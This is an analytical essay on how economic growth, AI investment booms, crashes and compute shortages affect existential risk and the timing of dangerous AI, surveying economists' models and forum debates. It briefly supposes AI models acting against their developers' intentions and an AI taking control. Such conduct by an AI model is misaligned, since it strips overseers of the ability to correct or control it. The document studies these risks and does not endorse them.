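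Economists measure the danger with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year for a civilization that has survived so far. Adding up the hazard over the years gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of survival is e^(−*H*). At 1 percent a year, a dangerous period of ten years ends in catastrophe with a probability of 9.5 percent. If growth is twice as fast and shortens the period to five years, the probability falls to 4.9 percent. But if a transition carries a 10 percent risk whenever it happens, faster growth brings that risk forward without reducing it.

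The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presented his first draft on the subject in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). A reader called riceissa compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through rain. Running helps in falling rain because the runner spends less time in it, but if the drops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit as many as the walker.

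The economist Li Gan applies the distinction to AI companies in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). A model in use can act against its developers' intentions, and each month of use gives it more chances to do so. Training a stronger model adds a danger that depends on how much stronger it is, whatever the pace. Slower development therefore prolongs exposure to existing models, and it makes the next one safer only if people use the time to prepare, for example by finding better ways to test it. Gan treats the productivity of that work as the central unknown, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger.

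### Why moving faster can be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model of state risk in which nobody makes any policy. The hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Technology includes vaccines as well as weapons, so a later level can be safer or more dangerous than an earlier one. As long as growth continues, civilization passes through each level once, and

cumulative hazard = the sum over all levels of (hazard rate at that level × time spent there).

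Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology and so lowers the total risk of catastrophe. It may seem to raise the risk to people living through it, because if technology is becoming more dangerous, faster growth makes the hazard rise sooner. A sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now would bring forward the dangers of that technology, but people would avoid the risk from the years in between.

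If the yearly risk of catastrophe never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast the economy grows. If the risk falls fast enough, survival is possible and faster growth improves the odds. Stopping growth makes catastrophe certain, because society stays forever at a level where the risk is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would face the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks recurred often enough, one of the repeated standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

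### Why richer societies choose more safety

Nothing in the model so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to make technology safer, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. If *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

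hazard rate = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, but giving up half of potential consumption cuts the hazard to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If people do both, they consume as much as before and face half the original hazard. This works only because *β* is larger than *α*, which is an assumption of the model. Otherwise, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero.

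Whether the planner makes the sacrifice depends on wealth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. In *Securing Posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a hundred years ago. A poor society in the model takes no precautions, so the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The curve resembles the environmental Kuznets curve, a hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

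In this model, long-term survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. That requires *γ*, the curvature of the utility function, to be above 1. Utility measures how well off people are. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never passes a ceiling. At 1 or below, further consumption stays attractive enough that people keep accepting too much risk.

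The simulation uses a *γ* of 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, and growth of 2 percent a year. The hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises for about 25 more years before falling. The resulting chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise this by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten years in which the yearly hazard is little more than 0.1 percent.

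Expecting growth can also make people safer. If the future looks more valuable, the planner has more reason to protect it and adopts stricter policy before the extra wealth arrives.

In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the result more cautiously. They say that some growth rate minimizes total risk, and that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Up to that rate, people don't have to choose between consumption and safety, but growth above it could be too fast.

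### When speed itself adds danger

Growth can be too fast if part of the risk comes from developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ*. Without a policy response, doubling the speed through some stretch of technology multiplies the cumulative hazard of that stretch by 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 0, the hazard rate doesn't depend on speed, so the cumulative hazard halves. If *ζ* is 1, every experiment carries a fixed risk and speed makes no difference to the total. If *ζ* is 2, the cumulative hazard doubles, as it might if scientists had to begin each experiment before learning from the last.

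Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which would destroy the civilization that draws it. Drawing faster means drawing any black ball sooner, but it doesn't add black balls to the urn. The only sure way to avoid one is to stop drawing, so if this were the only kind of risk, people would have a reason to stop inventing but no reason to slow down.

A policy response can make speed safer even when *ζ* is somewhat above 1, because a single precaution sometimes covers several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases helps protect against every biological experiment under way. But each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so doubling the number of experiments doubles the cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates how far experiments can share precautions.

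### Whether a race to dangerous AI is an exception

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself contributes to the danger. A race to build dangerous AI could meet both conditions.

The planner in the model weighs everybody's safety against everybody's consumption, which companies and governments in a race do not. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that this assumes away nearly the whole problem, and another reader copied his criticism into the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. A world that made decisions as the planner does would have no nuclear arsenals. But a country may build dangerous technology because its people fear being conquered, and they can fear that however rich they are.

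Currie (2026), in the draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, tries to model competition between AI teams. If racing makes the teams richer, they eventually stop racing, much as the Kuznets curve would suggest. But the outcome is still often inefficient, and teams may invest less in safety than a planner would. A team with a large lead may be able to choose the socially best level of safety and still win. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also treats a lack of coordination as a possible reason the hazard might not fall.

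In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's account, the policy failure has to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. This condition is hard to meet for a danger that continues for centuries, since later generations can correct bad policy. It is much easier to meet for AI, because nobody can correct the policy once an AI takes control, so a failure that lasts only a few years may be enough. Speed also adds danger if companies test their models less to keep up with a rival. A race in which developers cut safety work to win therefore falls under both exceptions, though one that a strong regulator supervises might fall under neither.

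### How much risk growth is worth

People might want AI-driven growth even if it raised the risk of extinction. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the next year, asks how much risk they should accept. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the tradeoff. Society should continue for as long as

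*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. Another year of AI then costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption in expected lives, and raises consumption by 10 percent.

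As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function. With consumption *c* set to 1 today, it is

utility = constant + *c*^(1 − *γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*),

or a constant plus log *c* when *γ* is 1. The curvature makes an enormous difference.

| *γ* | Years of AI growth | Consumption rises to | Extinction risk accepted |
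|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

At a *γ* of 2, utility is 7 − 1 ÷ *c*. It is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make people only a sixth better off. They should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 14 percent to get it. At a *γ* of 1, utility has no ceiling, and a 55-fold rise in consumption is worth a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

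The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, another year of it is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so society should stop immediately at every *γ* in the table. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year, and nobody can estimate the danger of AI precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. Jones also notes that the poor gain more from extra consumption than the rich do, and would accept more risk to get it.

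Jones's cautious results change if AI also helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra purchases do. Someone with a constant 1 percent chance of dying each year has a life expectancy of 100 years, and halving that chance would raise it to 200. A person who counted only expected years of life would accept up to a 50 percent risk of immediate death for that gain. Jones calculates more carefully, but also finds that large reductions in mortality can make large existential risks acceptable.

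These models give no reason to prefer slow growth to fast growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in Jones's framework, each proportional advance in technology carries the same risk at any speed. Jones is working out how far people should advance technology before they stop.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), considers what people should pay to lower the risk. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones modeled, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile, even for people who place no value on future generations.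 DT Next's *Future-proofing* puts that 1 percent at about $300 billion.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. At the same rate, a 1 percent risk from AI would justify spending about 13 percent of GDP in total, or 0.7 percent a year for twenty years. The annual figure is far below the 5 percent figure but close to the 1 percent one.

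Actual spending is much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the effort, partly because it leaves out consumption lost to regulation. Still, the gap is so wide that governments probably aren't behaving like the planner in their model.

### Whether spending would make people safe

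The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the Kuznets curve probably the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, but he doubts it works. He criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which some workers produce consumption goods and others produce safety. The hazard rises with the output of consumption goods and falls with that of safety.

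Thorstad objects that the gravest dangers come from technology, not consumption. A society could consume modestly and still know how to build a dangerous AI or engineer a disease. People use technology to produce goods, so he sees no reason to expect results about goods to apply to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model survives this criticism, and in that model technology does raise the hazard directly. But they still assume that people can make any technology safer by giving up enough consumption. Alex HT, who defended the 2020 version in the comments on Aschenbrenner's post, accepted that this assumption might fail for AI. Once people know how to build an AI of some level, the damage may be done whether they build one or a hundred.

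Safety work can also fail to reduce risk or even add to it. Thorstad gives the example of a large asteroid, which extra workers can't stop with present technology. Research on deflecting asteroids might help, but people would probably also use the technology for mining and war, and could end up sending an asteroid towards Earth. In terms of the newer model, he is questioning whether *β* is larger than *α*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would answer that if it isn't, slower growth won't prevent catastrophe either. Their conclusion about growth would then still hold, but this gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall.

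Thorstad still doubts whether societies will choose the right amount of safety. Every country benefits when another reduces existential risk, so each would rather leave the spending to others. Politicians with short terms in office have little reason to protect people in the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede the point and say that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

The hazard might also fall for reasons other than wealth. Wei Dai, commenting on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a later Thorstad paper, thought it would probably fall soon after technological maturity, when people have developed nearly every possible technology. They could then build defenses against all known dangers without worrying that a new invention would surprise them. This is a reason to hope for safety after the transition, but it doesn't settle how fast people should approach it.

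### Centuries or decades

In his 2019 comment, riceissa also asked why many of Aschenbrenner's graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. Over the first hundred years alone, the risk of extinction seemed higher with faster growth. He also mentioned Wei Dai's and Yudkowsky's 2013 arguments as further reasons to doubt the result.

Alex HT replied that the model describes general dynamics and that other parameter values could fit the whole curve into decades. But he agreed that if AI comes in the next 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth may never materialize. Trammell later agreed that the real hazard also depends on experiments that might go wrong, but guessed that most of the present danger comes from existing things such as nuclear weapons. If the current hazard were 1 percent a century, stopping growth might lower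 it only to 0.8 percent.

The newer simulation has the same problem with time, since more than 60 percent of its danger lies over a hundred years away. A 65 percent chance of survival corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.43. The coming century would contribute less than 0.16 of this, even if the hazard stayed at its peak after the first 25 years. If AI determines the future by 2040, for better or worse, most of the curve covers years after the outcome is settled.

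A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that if the risk is low now and AI would push it to a very high peak, it might be better to stay where we are. The chance of surviving twenty years at a hazard of 5 percent a year is 37 percent, the same as for a thousand years at 0.1 percent. Stopping before the peak would give people centuries to find a less dangerous way past it, though they would not be safe forever. The value of that time depends on whether they can make progress on safety while the rest of technology stands still.

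### What each side holds fixed

As Christiano argued in 2013, growth matters only because it speeds up some things less than others. Faster growth helps if some dangers build up over time regardless of growth, and hurts if some remedies take a fixed number of years. The economists and Yudkowsky disagree mainly because they focus on different effects.

| | Trammell and Aschenbrenner | The 2013 argument |
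|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Accumulates every year until the hazard nears zero | One event, the arrival of dangerous AI |
| Effect of faster growth | Less time at each level of technology | Less time before that event |
| What makes people safer | Better technology and more wealth | A long chain of consecutive research |
| Decision-maker | A planner who balances risk and consumption | Competing developers, some of them reckless |

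Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example very close to Yudkowsky's case. In it, technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of growth. The hazard in year *t* is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)^2. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

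The benefit of acceleration in the main simulation is so small that it could disappear if alignment research didn't speed up too. The ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by 1.011, assuming safety measures leap forward with everything else. Suppose alignment research stays behind, and people would otherwise have an 80 percent chance of surviving the arrival of AI. If losing ten years of research reduces that chance to 79 percent, the leap lowers the overall chance of survival.

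## How booms, recessions and shortages move the date

The 2013 debate and the economists' models mostly left out the steps between a growing economy and a more capable AI. Investors first have to spend money on AI. Companies then need chips, buildings and electricity, and they have to divide the resulting computing power between customers, experiments and training. The experiments and training then have to produce better models. A boom or recession changes the arrival date only if its effect carries through every step.

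### From the economy to AI investment

Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. That share is already larger than the telecom and fiber boom reached in the late 1990s. Rigzone's *Data Center Electricity Use Surges* reports International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was set to rise by another 75 percent in 2026.

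Ordinary economic growth makes little difference to AI spending when that spending is growing 75 percent a year. An economy that is 1 percent larger might spend 1 percent more on AI, but at that rate spending rises 1 percent in less than a week.

AI investment also doesn't depend on the rest of the economy doing well. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on factories fell 22 percent after adjusting for construction costs. The AI boom may have caused some of this weakness. The economy was already close to full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates, which discourages borrowing to build houses and other things.

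Interest rates and investors' mood affect AI more directly than general growth does. A company can ignore a modest rise in rates if it pays for data centers out of its profits, but not if it borrows. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that debt now seemed to fund much more of the spending on compute than when he first wrote about a possible crash. That spending has therefore become more sensitive to a financial crisis, though it is still not very sensitive to ordinary growth.

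### From money to chips and power

Spending can increase computing power only as fast as factories and electricity grids can supply it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that the prices of goods used in data centers, such as memory chips, had risen. Together with higher software prices, these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation.

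According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists the main shortages as memory, power equipment and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit. Although the IEA expects these shortages to last for years, it still projects that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. But in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, the planned data centers would need far more power than the grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all.

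Grids are especially slow to expand. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* says that a renewable power plant takes one to five years to build, about as long as some massive data centers, and that transmission lines take three to five times longer. The IEA is tracking 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. Finishing them would bring the total to about 50 gigawatts, only a threefold increase. Computing power can grow by more than that, because companies may start more sites and newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

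During a chip shortage, extra spending mostly raises prices and lengthens the queue of buyers. If spending falls a little, some buyers leave the queue but the factories still sell everything they make, so a mild recession might have almost no effect on the supply of computing power. A severe recession would leave chips unsold and discourage manufacturers from building new factories, which would reduce the supply for years.

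### From chips to research

The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). This growth was possible partly because the chip industry was already making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mainly for video games, and could switch its factories to AI chips. The industry can't make that switch again. By spring 2026 Anthropic was short of capacity, its services often failed, and its attempts to free up computing power had made its coding agent worse at least three times.

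Total chip capacity is an imperfect guide to how good new models will be, because companies choose how to use their chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains how this affected GPT-5. If OpenAI had kept increasing the size of its models at the earlier pace, GPT-5's initial training would have needed about 10^27 operations, which Josh You of Epoch AI estimated would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to run experiments and to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44 percent of its compute. It used less compute for GPT-5's initial training than for the previous model's, because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

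A recession could free chips for research, because a company that loses customers can run experiments on the chips they were using, as long as it can still afford them. But a company that is running out of cash may cut research first, since experiments don't bring in money immediately, as customers do.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much later AI would reach certain time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, and good ideas may get harder to find. After a while, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental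 compute grow in step, the result is simple:

growth rate of the time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute.

If compute grows half as fast as before, the time horizon does too. This depends on the assumption that compute, rather than the amount of research labor, limits progress. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve software fast enough to cause an explosion in ability without more hardware.

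Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a chart with logarithmic scales, estimated time horizon rose with compute in close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon a little under three times as long. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line may flatten at the top.

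They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute grows at about its earlier rate until around 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the growth rate of 2029–30 would continue and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the historical pace. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

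If the flattening of the curve in the test data is real, the delay for a one-week time horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven. The estimate changes much less if human researchers also contribute to better algorithms, since halving compute growth alone then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

Whitfill and colleagues calculated these delays using a seven-month doubling time, which is now out of date, as METR has since measured about four months. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, it reaches one working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins after that, so it would not delay the milestone.

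The recent acceleration at Anthropic also casts doubt on the model itself. If compute growth set the pace, the rate of progress shouldn't double unless compute growth speeds up, yet AP reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Experimental compute might have grown faster than training compute, which would partly reconcile the model with the acceleration, but METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

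METR predicted both effects in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and companies to partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. It also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. At the doubling rates METR has measured since, the best models entered that range in 2026.

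### Algorithms and the compute needed to find them

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent gains in AI capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a smaller initial training run, is one example.

This weakens the connection between large data centers and dangerous AI. If a company can build a leading model without an enormous training run, a shortage of chips for such runs won't stop it. But Kaplan added that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas on smaller models, so a company with less compute would make fewer discoveries.

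The model that Whitfill and colleagues use treats algorithmic progress as a result of experimental compute, so algorithms could account for most of the gains and a lasting shortage of compute would still slow algorithmic progress. The model would fail if AI researchers could make up for fewer experiments by choosing them better. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to say how far this has already happened. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

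### If the boom ends

By November 2026, investors had become nervous about AI. According to Paul Krugman's *After the Bubble Bursts*, shares in hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, had fallen 27 percent from their peak. Insurance against AI companies defaulting on their bonds had become much more expensive. Krugman thinks that if AI is a bubble and it bursts, a recession is almost certain and unemployment will stay high for several years.

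Furman gets a milder result using FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy, in which a bust is roughly a boom in reverse. If spending on data centers returned to normal and AI shares lost their gains, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, far short of a recession. He warns that this is only one model. Krugman relies on the history of earlier bubbles, whose aftermath was often worse than the size of the boom would suggest.

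The arrival date depends more on what happens to compute than on whether there is a recession. In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Todd guessed that a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might lengthen his timeline by "a couple of years". He pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than half several times in the preceding years, and that option prices implied about a 15 percent chance of this happening again in any given year. AI share prices might fall that far just because the companies' revenue didn't double in a year when investors expected it to.

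One of Todd's readers argued that a crash would slow AI much more than it would slow most technologies, because AI has depended on exponential growth in both investment and the number of researchers. A shortage of money would hardly have slowed the iPhone, since Apple held over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and couldn't find a good way to invest it. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But companies have already paid for much of the growth in compute over the next few years, so a cut in spending might take a couple of years to have an effect. This convinced the reader that a downward spiral was less likely than they had thought.

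Contracts such as Anthropic's already lock in some of this growth. Inc. Russia, citing a draft share prospectus seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over about ten years. It owes around 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the machines, or about $41 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year by the end of July, so it could afford these payments as long as sales held up. If sales fell sharply, the contracts could bankrupt it, and another company could then take over the computers, perhaps cheaply.

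A rough calculation shows how much the delay depends on when dangerous AI would otherwise arrive. Suppose that a crash has no effect on compute for two years and then permanently halves its growth rate. If *T* is the number of years until dangerous AI without the crash, and *s* is the share of progress that depends on compute growth, then for *T* above 2

delay = (*T* − 2) × *s* ÷ (2 − *s*).

| Arrival without a crash | Delay if all progress depends on compute growth | Delay if half of it does |
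|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | None | None |
| In 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| In 10 years | 8 years | 2 years 8 months |

A permanent slowdown in compute growth is an optimistic assumption for anyone who wants more time. If compute grew at half speed for three years and then returned to its old rate, the delay would be at most a year and a half. Todd's guess is therefore reasonable for someone who expects dangerous AI in five or ten years. In its November 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project considered an SAR likely to arrive in 2027. If one does, a crash in December 2026 would come too late to make much difference, unless it bankrupted a leading company or stopped work on nearly finished machines.

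A crash could also coincide with a longer timeline without causing it. If AI stopped improving, investors would sell, and the date would move because of whatever had stopped the progress. But a crash wouldn't have to mean that AI had stopped improving. Krugman describes a bubble in which AI is a remarkable technology but the companies paying for it can't capture enough of the profits. Cheap competition could ruin them while their models kept getting better. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* is therefore mistaken to infer from a bubble that large language models are neither artificial general intelligence nor a path to it.

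### Why general growth is a poor guide

In the simple model of the 2013 argument, capability effort grows at the same rate as the economy. AI investment no longer follows this pattern, since it has boomed while other investment declined. AI's effect on the economy is also becoming important, because AI has begun to contribute to growth.

Economists disagree about how much AI spending has added to American growth. In early 2026, many people believed that it had produced half or more of the previous year's growth. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that Goldman Sachs and others then concluded that the direct contribution was close to zero. The dispute is mostly about imports. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, and much of it comes from Asia. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an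 American company buys a foreign chip, the added imports cancel out the added investment.

Furman's estimate for late 2026 lies between these positions. By the third quarter, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, with about 1 percentage point of that going to imports. He estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent counting the stock market boom, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend. If data center spending keeps growing by half a percent of GDP each year, the buildout alone will have raised GDP by about 0.7 percent by the end of 2028. These figures exclude any productivity gains from workers using AI. Furman sees some signs of such gains but calls them debatable, and Carollo and colleagues find that the effect on productivity has been small so far.

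American GDP is a poor measure of how close dangerous AI is. A huge increase in computing power barely raises it when the chips are imported. And if AI starts to make workers much more productive, fast growth will be a sign that capable AI has already arrived, not just a cause of further progress.

*GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025) is an economic model in which AI progress and economic growth drive each other. Investment buys chips and pays for hardware and software research. These increase effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in AI. This cycle could keep accelerating, but the model includes several constraints that slow it. Building computing capacity quickly costs extra, energy is limited, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back production. Users of the model can also make its investors unsure how much compute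 automation will require, in which case the investors spend less at first and revise their beliefs as results come in.

*GATE* is better suited to studying this cycle than to predicting what an ordinary recession would do. It leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it can't compare a fast-growing economy with a slow one as Yudkowsky did. In the model, a single planner also makes all the investment decisions to maximize people's consumption over time, so there are no investors who panic and sell shares and no companies that keep building because a competitor is.

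### What interest rates imply

If investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, their expectations should affect prices now. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), named after the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the available information. They looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In a standard economic model,

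real interest rate ≈ impatience + *γ* × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction,

where *γ* is the curvature of the utility function, as in Jones's calculations. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. People who think they may soon be dead also have less reason to save. Friendly and unfriendly AI should therefore both raise interest rates, which makes the argument unusually useful for forecasting. Chow and colleagues also presented evidence from many countries that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

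If impatience is zero, *γ* is 1, and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 2 percent. If everybody became certain that growth would jump to 10 percent in ten years, the average rate over thirty years would rise to about 7.3 percent. The thirty-year real rate in the United States was below 2 percent when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, so either short timelines were wrong or investors were making an enormous mistake.

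The main objection is that investors may well be making that mistake, because the people who know better can't easily correct it. Someone who expects unfriendly AI could bet on higher interest rates, but would have no use for the winnings after it arrived. Even an optimist might lose money for years before rates moved, and few people have enough capital to shift the government bond market on their own. Chow and colleagues replied that a trader doesn't have to wait for AI itself and can profit as soon as other investors change their minds. That is true, but the trader still has to guess when they will. Todd, for one, thought the market was underpricing the long-term impact of AI, and had put about half of his equity investments into AI companies.

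Interest rates also change for many reasons unrelated to the arrival date. In Furman's model, the AI boom raises them because companies are spending so much in an economy with little spare capacity, even if nobody expects AI to transform anything. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI might save more, which would push rates down.

A high rate would also be little help in predicting the year. In the example above, the thirty-year rate is about 8.7 percent if the jump in growth comes in five years and about 9.7 percent if it comes in one. That one-point difference would be hard to separate from the effects of government borrowing. Low long-term rates are some evidence against a near transformation, but they are better evidence of what investors believe than of what AI researchers will achieve.

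### What a recession would do to safety work

A crash could hurt safety work sooner than capability research. Computers that companies have already ordered would keep arriving for a couple of years, while donors can cut grants within months. Todd notes that many AI safety funders own shares in AI companies. Some have stakes in Anthropic, and the foundation Good Ventures still seemed to be invested in Meta. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall at the same time, so donors might lose half their capital.

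Some donors hold AI shares as a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares rise and the donor has more to spend when the need is greatest. If the shares crash, the donor has less to spend, but there may be more time. Critics in the discussion of Todd's essay replied that donors who profit from AI companies have a reason to oppose restrictions on them. Todd shared the concern but thought selling could be very costly. If AI took off, AI companies might grow from about 5 percent of the stock market to more than half, and a donor who had avoided them would miss most of the gains.

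The hedge works only if the crash delays dangerous AI. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a crash reduces safety work by a third for three years. That cuts the work done before the deadline from five years' worth, at the present rate, to four. A one-year delay would make up for the lost work and leave an extra year for research whose steps have to happen in sequence. But if dangerous AI is only one year away, the crash comes too late to delay it, and safety researchers lose a third of the work they could still have done.

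Safety teams at AI companies depend on the same investors and customers as the rest of the company. Anthropic measured its use of AI research compute for one week in July 2026 and found that 6 percent went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, so a company could protect it cheaply during a crisis, but it might still cut the work if managers thought it didn't help sell products. Researchers outside the companies could benefit, because unsold computing power would be cheap to rent and laid-off engineers might be easier to hire.

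Political attention would be harder to replace. Todd expects that after a crash, many people would dismiss those who had warned about AI as alarmists taken in by a bubble. Laws would be harder to pass for some years, and less money and more hostile press coverage would damage morale. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly predicts that the public would come to see talk of dangerous AI as a sales pitch, because AI companies have used it to attract investors. Governments could lose interest in the risk while companies were still switching on the computers they had ordered during the boom.

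## Dividing effort between early and late arrival dates

Forecasters who study the same evidence give dates decades apart for dangerous AI, and a crash or a chip shortage could change any of these dates. Anyone choosing what to work on or fund therefore has to plan for several possible deadlines. Work that suits one deadline may be useless for another. Someone who starts a doctorate today won't finish in time if AI takes control in 2028, while a safety test designed for today's models may be obsolete by 2045.

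### When each kind of work is worth most

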